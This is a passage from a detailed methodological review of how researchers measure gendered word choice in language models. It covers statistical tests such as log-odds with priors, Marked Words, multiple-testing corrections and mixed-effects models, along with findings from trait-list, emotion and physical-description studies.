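δ = ln[ (*y*(women) + α) / (*n*(women) + α₀ − *y*(women) − α) ] − ln[ (*y*(men) + α) / (*n*(men) + α₀ − *y*(men) − α) ]

Its variance is approximately

σ² ≈ 1 / (*y*(women) + α) + 1 / (*y*(men) + α)

and the score is *z* = δ / σ. Small counts make the variance large, so a rare word needs a very lopsided split to get a high score. If a word had no gender association, its *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

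The table shows this calculation for the invented counts. For "warm", the prior is 30 in 10,000, the word's average rate in the two sets of texts.

| | "Warm" | "Stunning" |
|---|---|---|
| Count in 10,000 adjectives about women | 40 | 3 |
| Count in 10,000 adjectives about men | 20 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | about 2.0 | infinite |
| *z* without a prior | about 2.5 | undefined |
| Prior | 30 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
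| *z* with the prior | about 1.8 | about 1.2 |

With the prior, the counts for "warm" become 70 and 50, which gives a log-odds ratio of about 0.34 and a standard error of √(1/70 + 1/50), or about 0.19. "Stunning" has a larger ratio but a lower score, so "warm" ranks above it, as one would want.

The prior also moved *z* for "warm" from above 1.96 to below it, but that result depends on the size chosen for the prior. With a prior a tenth as large (3 occurrences in 1,000 words), *z* would be about 2.4. "Stunning" would stay below the threshold with either prior. Researchers who report only a list of significant words should therefore say how large their prior was.

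In the Senate speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and brought in "alive", "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues still considered the method better at ranking words than at selecting them, because it gives no natural cutoff. For selection, they proposed a different prior that sets most differences to exactly zero.

### Marked Words

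Cheng and colleagues based Marked Words on this method. Marked Words compares texts about a marked group, such as women, with texts about the default group, men, using the other texts in the dataset as the prior. It keeps words with a *z* above 1.96. Because it needs no lexicon, it can pick up appearance words such as "petite".

For intersecting groups, a word has to pass the test against each default group separately. A word distinguishes Asian women, for example, only if it is significantly more common in their descriptions than in those of White people and also than in those of men. This excludes some, but not all, words that reflect only race or only gender. "Her" appears in the lists for Black, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latina women because it distinguishes them both from men and from White people, only a third of whose descriptions are about women. A word on the list for Asian women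 may therefore be typical of women in general.

As a check, Cheng and colleagues also ranked words using a classifier trained to tell the groups' descriptions apart and using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two word distributions differ. The top words overlapped considerably, so they don't depend heavily on one formula. But all three methods used the same descriptions, so the agreement doesn't show that other prompts would produce the same words.

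The published lists of words that passed the test include uninformative ones, such as "a" for men, "or" for White people and "the" for Middle Eastern people. Very common words can pass even when their frequency differs only slightly between groups. If "the" appeared 1,100 times in 20,000 words about women and 1,000 times in 20,000 words about men, its odds ratio would be only 1.1, but its *z*-score, calculated without a prior, would be about 2.3.

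### The calibrated version

Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) developed Calibrated Marked Words in *More of the Same* because the original method flagged words such as "the" and "be". The original method was also sensitive to the amount of text and to differences in length between groups. Part of the reason is that the prior consists of the other texts in the dataset, so a study with more groups has a larger prior, which lowers every word's *z*.

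They made two changes. The first is a hybrid prior that weights the generated texts at 0.15 and the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from 1961, at 0.85. The second is a calibration step that uses a set of common words and rescales each group's prior so that its total for those words stays in a fixed proportion to the group's own total, so a group with longer texts gets a larger prior.

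Mickel and colleagues compared the two methods on descriptions of software engineers whose gender the prompt specified. Only the original method flagged "back", "boy" and "children" for men and "one", "being" and "been" for women. Only the calibrated method flagged "analytical" and "startup" for men and "supportive" and "resilience" for women. The calibrated method's words are much more useful, but the comparison favors that method because the researchers had also chosen its 0.15 weight using descriptions of software engineers.

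Mickel and colleagues set the strength of each prior by searching for the value that gave the most significant words without including common ones. After such a search, there is no reason to expect the 1.96 threshold to give the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The new lists still contain first names, such as "Jason" and "Ellie". The formulas printed by Mickel and colleagues also use the default group's word total for both groups, while Monroe and colleagues use each group's own. If the software does the same as the printed formulas, differences in length could still affect the scores.

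### Choice rates, category shares and embeddings

Simpler statistics suit studies in which the model picks words from a list. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, asked models to choose ten words for a person of stated gender, age and occupation. They divided the rate at which a model chose a word for women by the rate for men:

ratio = ( *C*(women) / *N*(women) ) / ( *C*(men) / *N*(men) )

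*C* is the number of times the model chose the word, and *N* is the number of prompts. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Zhao and colleagues call this score disparate impact, a term from research on fair classification.

The ratio of rates is almost the same as the odds ratio for rare words, but the two differ for common ones. If a model chose "dedicated" for 60% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of rates would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 2.25. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing which ratio each one reports. Either ratio could be 1.5 by chance if there were few prompts, because neither is a significance test.

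When researchers score whole documents, they usually compare averages. Wan and colleagues calculated the percentage of agentic sentences in each letter, then used a *t*-test to compare letters for men and women. The version that they and Islam give divides the difference between the two means by its standard error:

*t* = (mean(men) − mean(women)) / √( *s*²(men)/*n*(men) + *s*²(women)/*n*(women) )

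Here *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of documents. Each document contributes one score, so a single letter that repeats "leader" ten times can't dominate the result, as it could in a total word count.

Wan and colleagues also applied the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to their lists of salient words. For each list, the test measures how much closer the words are, on average, to men's names than to women's names in an embedding, then compares the two lists. A second version replaces the names with career and family words. Because the embedding comes from other text, the score reflects how people generally use the listed words and doesn't measure how often the model used them.

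This use of the test is also somewhat circular. Wan and colleagues ran it only on salient words that fit one of their nine lexicon categories, several of which consist of gender stereotypes. Words selected that way are likely to be associated with gender in an embedding whatever the letters contain, so a positive score is weak evidence of bias beyond the word lists.

Mickel and colleagues avoid WEAT because it requires carefully curated word sets, and two lists of significant words can differ in many ways at once. Instead, they measure the distance from each word on one list to the closest word on a reference list, then average those distances. They use this average to check whether the words a model uses for women when the prompt doesn't specify gender resemble those it uses when the prompt specifies a woman.

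### Testing many words at once

A threshold of 1.96 is reasonable for one word chosen in advance, but a collection of letters may contain thousands of words. Without a prior, about 50 of every 2,000 words with no gender association would still exceed 1.96 in the direction of women, and about 50 in the direction of men. A prior reduces these numbers by an amount that depends on the prior's size.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 2,000 words tested, the threshold for *z* rises from 1.96 to about 4.2. The *z*-score for "warm" would fall below that threshold without a prior, and reaching it would take nearly three times as much text at the same rates. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real differences.

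Rickman used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the words flagged. For each word, he compared total counts with a chi-squared test, or with Fisher's exact test if the word appeared fewer than five times for either gender. He also ran a Poisson regression, a model for counts, with the source document as a variable, and used a special version for words that never appeared for one gender. He counted a word as different only if it passed both the corrected test of totals and the regression, so a single unusual document was unlikely to put a word on the list.

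Researchers can also increase the number of tests by trying many models, prompts and settings, as well as many words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which tests the correction will cover, and disclosing any prompts that the researchers tried and abandoned. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a significant result came from the only test or was the strongest of fifty.

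### Repeated outputs are not independent

All these tests assume that observations are independent, but words in the same letter are not. A model that describes Elena as "warm" in one paragraph may well repeat the word in the next, so 40 occurrences might come from only 15 letters, and *z* would then overstate the evidence. One remedy is to count the documents that contain the word instead of its total occurrences, as *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) did when comparing human text with versions edited by ChatGPT.

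Generating more letters doesn't fully solve the problem either. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from a model's output, but they are not like answers from different people. A thousand letters for Kelly and a thousand for Joseph can show precisely how a model treats those two names with that prompt. But they are weak evidence of how it treats women and men in general, because the names may also suggest different ages, classes or ethnicities.

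Suppose a researcher generates 100 letters for each of ten women's names, and differences between names account for 5% of the variation in scores. The 1,000 letters then carry about as much information about women's names in general as 170 independent letters would. An ordinary *t*-test would treat all 1,000 as independent and make the standard error less than half as large as it should be.

Mixed-effects models handle this by estimating several sources of variation together. A simple version is

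score = β₀ + β₁ × gender + *u*(name) + *v*(prompt) + error

The coefficient β₁ is the average gender difference. The terms *u* and *v* are random effects, which treat the names and prompts as samples from a larger population. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares ignoring such variation to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, where researchers treat the stimuli they used as if no others existed. If a study takes one output per prompt, random variation between outputs can look like an effect of the prompt.

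Rickman's sentiment analysis had 29,616 rows but only 617 source documents, each summarized once for each of 48 combinations of gender, model and length limit. He therefore gave each document its own baseline. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, did something similar for masked language models, which predict a hidden word in a sentence. They used random effects for the trait word and the sentence template, such as "my father is a cautious person".

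These baselines let a template raise or lower scores for both genders equally, but they don't let the gap between genders differ from one template to another. With only six templates, a few unusual ones could produce much of the average gap, and the model's margin of error would still be small. Letting the gender effect vary between templates would address this, although six templates are few for estimating that variation.

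Dependence between texts can also make a study more precise. When a researcher gives a model the same biography once for a woman and once for a man, the two letters it writes share much of their content. Comparing the letters within each pair removes that shared variation, which an unpaired *t*-test leaves in.

Another feature of the prompt, such as the order of names, can affect a model's choice more than gender does. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between two names strongly preferred the first. The study therefore used a mixed-effects model to estimate how demographic attributes changed the chance of choosing the second name. If one gender's name had always come first, the preference for the first name could have looked like a gender bias.

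### Statistical significance and size of effect

A significance test measures how incompatible the data are with no difference, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. If the invented example had ten times as much text, with "warm" at 400 and 200 in 100,000 adjectives, the odds ratio would still be 2.0, but *z* without a prior would rise from 2.5 to 8.0. A higher *z* therefore doesn't mean a word is more strongly gendered.

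Wan and colleagues compared how often agentic sentences appeared in ChatGPT's letters for men and for women. They report a *t* of 10.47, with a *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference) of about 10⁻²⁵. If the 6,028 letters were split evenly by gender, the gap was about 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. If the scores were also roughly bell-shaped, a random letter for a man would be more agentic than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time. The difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it would be hard to notice in a single pair of letters.

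A small sample can also make *t* small. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) compared 400 model-written essays about men with 400 about women. Under a neutral prompt, 61.0% of sentences about men and 59.1% of those about women were agentic. That gives a *t* of about 1.6, which is not significant, but the same gap with 1,600 essays per gender would give about 3.3. The gap is only about 0.12 standard deviations at either sample size. When the researchers deliberately biased the prompt, the agentic share for women fell by more than 1.7 standard deviations.

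Shrestha and colleagues made effect size part of their definition of bias. They calculated *R*², the proportion of variation in scores that gender explains, and classed a model as unbiased if this was below 0.01, even when the difference was statistically significant. When they repeated an earlier study of 104 nouns, they again found a significant association favouring men, but gender explained only 6% of the variation. Such a cutoff stops researchers from treating every detectable difference as important. But "unbiased" is too strong a word for a model that falls below it, because a small difference could still affect many people if the model writes millions of letters.

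Comparing two significance tests can also mislead. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated candidates for jobs whose advertisements used either agentic or communal language. Women's average score was 6.72 with agentic advertisements and 7.53 with communal ones, a significant difference after Bonferroni correction. Men's scores rose from 6.85 to 7.11, which was not significant. The paper treats this contrast as clear gender bias, but a significant increase for women and a non-significant one for men don't establish that the increases differ. That would require testing whether the women's increase of about 0.8 was larger than the men's increase of about 0.3.

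## Sentence completions and trait lists: which words models choose for each gender

The most direct way to learn which trait words a model links to a gender is to ask for them. Some researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "She was very", and collect what it writes next. Others give it a list of words and have it pick the ones that suit a particular person. Still others name a group, such as women, and ask for its typical traits.

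Sentence stems, word lists and questions about groups all isolate the gender cue well, because nothing else in the prompt has to change, but they give the model different amounts of freedom. The model can complete a sentence stem with anything, while a word list limits it to words the researchers chose. A question about a group prompts the model to generalise in ways it might never apply to an individual.

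### Completing a sentence

OpenAI tested GPT-3, the base model it introduced in 2020, with sentence stems such as "He was very", "She was very", "He would be described as" and "She would be described as". For each stem, the researchers generated 800 continuations of about 50 tokens at a temperature of 1, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together made up 90% of the probability. They used a part-of-speech tagger to find adjectives and adverbs among the 100 most skewed words. The table shows the ten most skewed towards each pronoun and how often each appeared.

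| Skewed towards "he" | Count | Skewed towards "she" | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 16 | optimistic | 12 |
| mostly | 15 | bubbly | 12 |
| lazy | 14 | naughty | 12 |
| fantastic | 13 | easy-going | 12 |
| eccentric | 13 | petite | 10 |
| protect | 10 | tight | 10 |
| jolly | 10 | pregnant | 10 |
| stable | 9 | gorgeous | 28 |
| personable | 22 | sucked | 8 |
| survive | 7 | beautiful | 158 |

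OpenAI concluded that GPT-3 more often described women by their appearance and used a wider range of adjectives for men. The count for "beautiful" strongly supports this, at 158 against an average of 23.9 for all the words counted with "she". The evidence from the other words is much weaker. Most of them appeared fewer than 20 times, and the table doesn't give their counts for the other pronoun, so readers can't calculate an odds ratio. For example, "jolly" appeared ten times for men, but it could have appeared once or six times for women.

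The researchers also counted words anywhere in a continuation, whether or not they described the person. "He was very tired, and the house was large" would add "large" to the men's count. Some of the 158 uses of "beautiful" may describe a daughter, a dress or a view. The parser that Hoyle and colleagues used on books would have removed such cases. The tagger also made mistakes, since "protect", "survive" and "sucked" are not adjectives or adverbs.

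Because GPT-3 is a base model, these words reflect its training text fairly directly. Researchers usually question instruction-tuned chatbots in other ways.

### Choosing from a list

Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's models a fixed list of 108 words. To build it, they asked ChatGPT for the words that best describe various occupations, then translated the English results into French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They sorted the words into five categories:

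- standout, such as "intelligent" and "skilled"
- personality quality, such as "ambitious" and "reliable"
- communal, such as "caring" and "patient"
- outlook, meaning looks and style, such as "cute" and "elegant"
- imaginative, such as "creative" and "curious"

These categories don't match the usual division into agentic and communal words. "Assertive" and "ambitious" share a category with "diligent" and "trustworthy", so a male lean in that category may not come from the words about assertiveness. "Meticulous" counts as communal, and "experienced" appears in two categories. Almost every word is a compliment, so the test could not show whether a model insults one gender more than the other.

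Each prompt asked for ten words to describe one person. Three names, three ages, two genders and 20 occupations gave 360 prompts per language. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One example compares two 20-year-old doctors, Joseph and Ashley. Both answers included "meticulous", "responsible", "dedicated" and "professional". The remaining six words were:

| Joseph | Ashley |
|---|---|
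| knowledgeable | empathetic |
| intelligent | trustworthy |
| compassionate | loving |
| ambitious | patient |
| resourceful | innovative |
| skilled | detail-oriented |

By the study's own categories, Joseph got five standout words and two communal ones, while Ashley got one standout word and four communal ones.

In the full results, all three models chose personality-quality and standout words more often for men in all six languages, although the difference for standout words was slight for GPT-3 in Spanish, GPT-3.5 in French and GPT-4 in Japanese. The models chose communal words more often for women in every language, but only slightly so in Japanese with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhao and colleagues call many of these differences significant, meaning that the ratio of choice rates was far from 1. A larger version of the study, published in 2025, used four names and 50 occupations, which made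 1,200 prompts per language. Native speakers reviewed the prompts, and the conclusions were the same.

Because every answer contains exactly ten words, the male lean in some categories and the female lean in others depend on each other. Each extra communal word for Ashley takes the place of a word from another category. A model with only a slight preference for describing women as "loving" and "patient" would therefore also appear to avoid describing them as "intelligent" and "skilled". In a letter, the model could include all four words by writing a longer paragraph.

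### From the word back to the gender

In a second task, Zhao and colleagues supplied the trait word and had the model choose the gender by filling the blank in sentences like "___ is the most empathetic person I have ever seen" with "he" or "she". They repeated this ten times for each of the 108 words, or 1,080 prompts per language, and reported results for GPT-3.5.

The pronoun-choice task covers English, Chinese and Japanese. It leaves out French and Spanish because their adjectives have masculine and feminine forms. A French sentence containing "compétitive" rather than "compétitif" would hint at a gender before the model chose a pronoun. The first task avoided this problem by listing both forms, since its prompt already stated the person's gender. Korean is also missing, although its adjectives don't have gendered forms.

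GPT-3.5 strongly favoured "he" for standout and personality-quality words, and "she" for words about looks. For communal and imaginative words, it showed hardly any preference. This seems to contradict the first task, in which communal words leaned clearly towards women in most languages. The two results can be compatible, however, because the tasks measure different probabilities. Bayes' rule relates them:

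P(she | word) / P(he | word) = [ P(word | woman) / P(word | man) ] × [ P(she) / P(he) ]

The first task estimates the ratio in the first brackets. The second task also depends on how often the model writes "she" or "he" in such sentences overall. Suppose it writes "she" twice for every three times it writes "he". A communal word that is 1.5 times as likely for a woman would then have a ratio of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 in the second task, and a standout word with a ratio of 0.8 would fall to about 0.53. A general tendency to write "he" could therefore produce the pattern the researchers found. This is only one possible explanation, because a model's answers to two differently worded prompts need not be consistent with Bayes' rule. Testing it would require the same sentence without a trait word.

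The finding about looks also appeared in free text. The researchers had the models write two-line dialogues between two women, two men, or a woman and a man, 100 for each combination in each language. In the published version, student volunteers labelled the topics. GPT-4's dialogues between two women were about appearance 46% of the time in Chinese, 52% in Japanese and 40% in Korean, but only 6% to 8% of the time in the three European languages. For dialogues between two men, the figure never exceeded 2%. These are topics of conversation rather than descriptions, but the model produced them without a list of words like "cute" and "elegant" to choose from.

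### Listing the characteristics of a group

Psychologists have long asked people questions about whole groups, so models' answers to the same questions can be compared directly with people's. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) questioned 97 people and three models about seven groups: women, men, non-binary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexual people and heterosexual people. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2 in August 2024, when all three were widely used.

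In the rating task, people and models scored, from 1 to 5, how well words for warmth and competence fitted society's view of each group. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 placed the groups in much the same relative positions as people did, with women highest in warmth and men highest in competence. The models gave higher ratings overall, with averages between 3 and 4, compared with 2 to 4 for people. Unlike the rest, Gemini tended to give groups lower competence ratings when it gave them higher warmth ratings.

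In the elicitation task, respondents chose their own keywords. The models had to give five keywords for each group, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times. The table shows the most frequent answers.

| | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | emotional, caring, weak, nurturing, insecure | strong, leader, confident, aggressive, leaders | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak |
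| GPT-3.5 | compassionate, empathetic, nurturing, emotional, multitasking | competent, assertive, traditional, conservative, confident | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive |
| Gemini 1.5 | nurturing, empathetic, emotional, communicative, intuitive | strong, rational, independent, competitive, provider | fluid, creative, brave, open-minded, diverse |
| Llama 2 | vulnerable, brave, creative, nurturing, emotional | intelligent, confident, friendly, ambitious, hardworking | gender fluidity, androgyny, expressiveness, vibrant, creativity |

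"Nurturing" and "emotional" appear in all four lists for women and in none for men. The models therefore reproduced the familiar stereotypes of women and men. For non-binary people, human respondents mostly gave insults, while the models gave compliments or words about gender itself. Ostrow and Lopez conclude that survey questions elicit negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities from both people and models. For non-binary people, the ratings support this better than the keywords do. The researchers point out that "brave" and "courageous", though flattering, hint at hardship.

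The wording of the prompts affects what these lists show. The prompt stated "I am not interested in your personal beliefs" and asked how other people see the group. "Nurturing" is a correct answer to that question, because many people hold this stereotype of women. Nicolas and Caliskan similarly asked for 50 characteristics based on what most Americans would think. Such tests show that a model has learned a stereotype, but not that it will apply the stereotype when asked for a biography of a particular woman.

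Ostrow and Lopez had the models write 50 descriptions and stories about members of each group. They ranked nouns, verbs and adjectives by how likely a word is in texts about one group, divided by how likely it is in texts about any group. They call this an odds ratio, though it is a ratio of probabilities. The top words for women included "kindness" for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and "beautiful" and "waist" for Llama 2. "Shoulders" was in the top five for men with all three models. Other words just reflect the plot of a few stories, such as "dragon" for men and "mountains" for women, both from GPT-3.5.

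The stories differed most clearly in what happened to the characters. One non-binary character "often felt misunderstood", and another drew whispers and sideways glances. "Challenges" was among Llama 2's top words for non-binary people. The keywords for this group were almost all positive, so a study of keywords alone would have missed the emphasis on suffering. On warmth and competence, the stories matched the human survey less closely than the models' survey answers did.

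### Emotion words

Emotion words usually describe a reaction rather than a lasting trait, but they also suggest what a person is like. Anger implies that someone will act on a grievance, and sadness implies helplessness. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as a man or as a woman and to name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation. A small Llama 2 model answered "sadness" as a woman and "anger" as a man for the situation "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". The woman who originally described the argument had felt angry.

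The situations came from an international survey in which about 3,000 people described occasions when they felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used 7,586 of these events, three wordings of the role instruction and five models. After they removed answers of more than one word, 212,936 remained.

| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
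| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

All five models leaned the same way on these six emotions, but by very different amounts. The largest Llama 2 model gave "anger" 3,270 times when answering as a man and 645 times when answering as a woman, about five times as often. The counts were 1,607 and 878 for GPT-4, and 3,109 and 2,608 for the small model Mistral 7B. The researchers state that the direction never changed between models, but in their own counts it did for shame. The smallest Llama 2 model gave "shame" more often as a woman (2,155 against 1,603), while GPT-4 gave it more often as a man (257 against 168).

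These ratios also exaggerate the models' underlying preferences. The models ran at temperature 0, so each always gave its most likely answer. If a model gave "anger" a probability of 40% and "sadness" 39% when answering as a man, and the reverse as a woman, it would always answer "anger" as a man and "sadness" as a woman. Even so, in 53% of the cases where the models answered "anger" as a man, they also answered "anger" as a woman.

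In a further test, Llama 2 13B chose from the survey's seven emotions, and the researchers compared its answers with what respondents had reported. When answering as a man, the model identified 93% of the angry events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. When answering as a woman, it identified 98% of the sad events, but only 46% of its "sadness" answers were correct. The model thus overused the stereotypical emotion in each role, so real differences between men's and women's feelings don't explain the pattern. The survey can't show whether men are angry more often in daily life, because it deliberately collected examples of every emotion.

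### Role play and plain questions

The role instructions may have caused much of this effect. One required the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and another described staying true to the role's characteristics as critical. The events gave no other information about the person, so the model had little except gender to base a character on.

In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models attribute different emotions to men and women. They took 1,000 automatically written captions of photographs and made versions that differed only in whether the person was a man or a woman. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, picked the emotions the person was probably feeling from a list of 26. Only four of 155 comparisons between the genders were statistically significant, fewer than the eight or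 so expected by chance at the usual threshold. None of the four involved GPT-5 mini.

Better models don't seem to be the main reason for the contrast, since both studies tested a version of Mistral 7B, which showed no significant gender difference in anger in the caption study. But that study was much smaller, and its chi-squared test didn't account for the pairing of the captions, so it could have missed a gap as modest as Mistral's in the role-play study. A fivefold difference like the largest Llama 2 model's would have been hard to miss if anger was at all common.

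Other role-play studies agree with the earlier result. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) combined gender with nationality and found more anger for men, more sadness and fear for women, and similar levels of joy for both. In *AI Will Always Love You* (2025), a study of romantic companion personas, models assigned a male role chose "anger" in response to abuse more often than models assigned a female role. The stereotype appears reliably when a model has to act as a man or a woman. There is much less evidence that the same models infer more anger from a description of a man.

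Free text can also lack gender differences that a forced choice would produce. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) analysed ChatGPT's writing about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and a person of unspecified gender, with 40 texts for each. Forms of "resilience" were the most common descriptor for all four, and "determination" was also near the top for each. "Authenticity" was common only for the non-binary character. With so few texts, the study could have missed differences in rarer words, but it found nothing like the split between "nurturing" women and "assertive" men. In the pronoun tests in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), scores also changed substantially when models chose between ready-made sentences instead of writing their own.

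### Trained caution

Direct questions are also the easiest for a model to recognise as a test of prejudice. Ostrow and Lopez turned off Gemini 1.5's safety settings because it refused about a third of the prompts in their pilot. Models also generally refused to apply negative words such as "cold" to a group, so the researchers offered them only positive words, while people could choose from both. If a model never calls non-binary people "cold" under these conditions, it may have no such association, or it may not have been offered the word.

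How readily a model answers can also vary with gender. Answering as a woman insulted by a man, Llama 2 13B gave a disclaimer that a machine has no emotions before naming "hurt", but answering as a man, it named "anger" with no disclaimer. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, found that models declined to answer disproportionately often about the non-binary category, especially if they were instruction-tuned or proprietary. These missing answers can create or hide gender differences in the results.

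Researchers often drop the models that refuse, as Pauli and colleagues did with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 in one of their experiments. The remaining sample then overrepresents less cautious models, and the results provide little evidence about the newest ones. A refusal also doesn't show that a model treats the genders alike in ordinary writing, where the request doesn't mention stereotypes.

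### Results for 2026 models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated a 2024 study with ten newer models. Like the pronoun task, their test has models infer gender from a description. They presented phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!", and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. Each model responded ten times to each of 20 feminine and 20 masculine phrases. Most phrases were about toys, hobbies and colours, though some contrasted traits such as "caring" and "tough".

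They scored each answer 0 if the gender fitted the stereotype, 1 if it was the opposite and 0.5 if the writer was non-binary. In the 2024 study, three OpenAI models had given masculine phrases to girls far more readily than feminine phrases to boys. Among the newer models, only two showed a significant difference in that direction:

| Model | Average score, feminine phrases | Average score, masculine phrases | Significant difference |
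|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | no |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | yes |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | yes |

Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast and Microsoft Copilot also showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed one only when the analysis included three pairs of control phrases that stated the writer's gender outright.

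A model can score equally on feminine and masculine phrases while following the stereotype for both. GPT-5.5 treated the two almost identically because it nearly always gave the doll to a girl and the action figure to a boy. All ten models mostly followed the stereotype for both kinds of phrase, but they differed in which exceptions they made. Qwen3.6 sometimes chose a boy for a feminine phrase, but in 200 answers it never chose a girl for a masculine one.

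## Ratings and association tests: which gender models link to a given word

Bolzoni and Capraro gave models a phrase about a doll and asked who might have written it, to test which gender the models inferred from the phrase. Researchers can ask the same question about a single adjective or a short phrase. The answer may differ from what a model's descriptions of people suggest, because a word can be strongly associated with one gender and still be rare in descriptions of that gender.

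Suppose a model writes 1,000 descriptions of women and 1,000 of men. "Kind" appears in 400 of the women's and 300 of the men's, and "petite" appears in 20 of the women's and one of the men's. "Kind" is 20 times as common as "petite" in the women's descriptions. But a description containing "petite" has a 95% chance of being about a woman (20 of 21), compared with 57% for one containing "kind" (400 of 700).

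The gender a model links to a given word also depends on how often each gender appears in the texts overall, which may have affected GPT-3.5's choices in the pronoun-filling task.

### Ratings of physical features

Fairness and accessibility researchers often recommend that image-description systems mention visible features, such as short hair or a defined jawline, instead of guessing a stranger's gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan and colleagues (not the team that studied recommendation letters) tested whether such features are gender-neutral. Their dataset, GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes), contains 316 phrases such as "an hourglass figure". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generated 170, people looking at pictures of faces supplied 50, and the other 96 came from six popular novels, including *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

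In all, 304 people in the United States gave 14,706 ratings. They judged, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that someone would say a woman, a man or a non-binary person had the feature described by a phrase. Nobody rated the same phrase for more than one gender, which discouraged direct comparisons. Each question specified a gender, but comparing a phrase's three average ratings shows which gender it suggests. The ratings can also show that a phrase scores high for all three, which a forced choice between "he" and "she" could not.

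For 53% of the phrases, people gave significantly higher ratings for one gender than for the others. That is about 167 phrases, compared with the roughly 16 that chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Average ratings were 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people. Significant differences were most common (68% to 73%) among phrases for which the rating for non-binary people fell between those for women and men. Few phrases were rated highest for non-binary people, and those differences were less often significant.

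The 53% probably depends on where the phrases came from. Among phrases from the picture task, ratings for women and men correlated at −0.61, so features typical of one tended to be untypical of the other. Among phrases from novels, the correlation was +0.27. The picture task may explain much of this contrast, since the researchers asked people which features made a face look like a woman's, a man's or a non-binary person's, while novelists mention a character's eyes or hands for many other reasons.

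### How closely models agree with people

Wan and colleagues asked 16 models the same question and correlated each model's ratings with the average human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with an average correlation of 0.669 across the three genders. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did worst at 0.173, and its ratings for non-binary people were almost uncorrelated with the human ones (−0.043). Overall, proprietary models did only slightly better than open ones.

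Whether 0.669 is a good score depends on how far people agree with one another. One baseline correlates each rater's answers with the average of everyone else's, then averages those correlations. This shows how well a typical person would do. A second baseline estimates the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, given the noise that remains in the human averages:

ceiling = √( σ²(phrases) / ( σ²(phrases) + σ²(raters) / *k* ) )

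Here σ²(phrases) measures how much the true ratings vary between phrases, σ²(raters) measures how much individual raters vary around the true rating, and *k* is the number of raters per phrase. If the two variances were 1 and 3 and each phrase had 16 raters, the ceiling would be about 0.92, but a typical person would reach only about 0.46. In this example, a model at 0.67 would agree with the average better than most people do but still be well below the ceiling.

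Human raters agreed most about women, less about men and least about non-binary people. The models' correlations for women and non-binary people were around or above the typical-rater baseline. Wan and colleagues conclude that the models match human ratings less well for men, but this is true only relative to the baselines. In all nine models with published figures for each gender, the raw correlation was lowest for non-binary people. GPT-4o's correlations, for example, were 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people.

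Correlation also ignores how extreme the ratings are. A model that squeezed the human ratings evenly into the range from 3 to 5 would still correlate perfectly with them. The 16 models favoured ratings from 3 to 5 and gave 6 and 7 less often than people did. They could therefore put phrases in roughly the right order while understating how strongly people link some of them to a gender.

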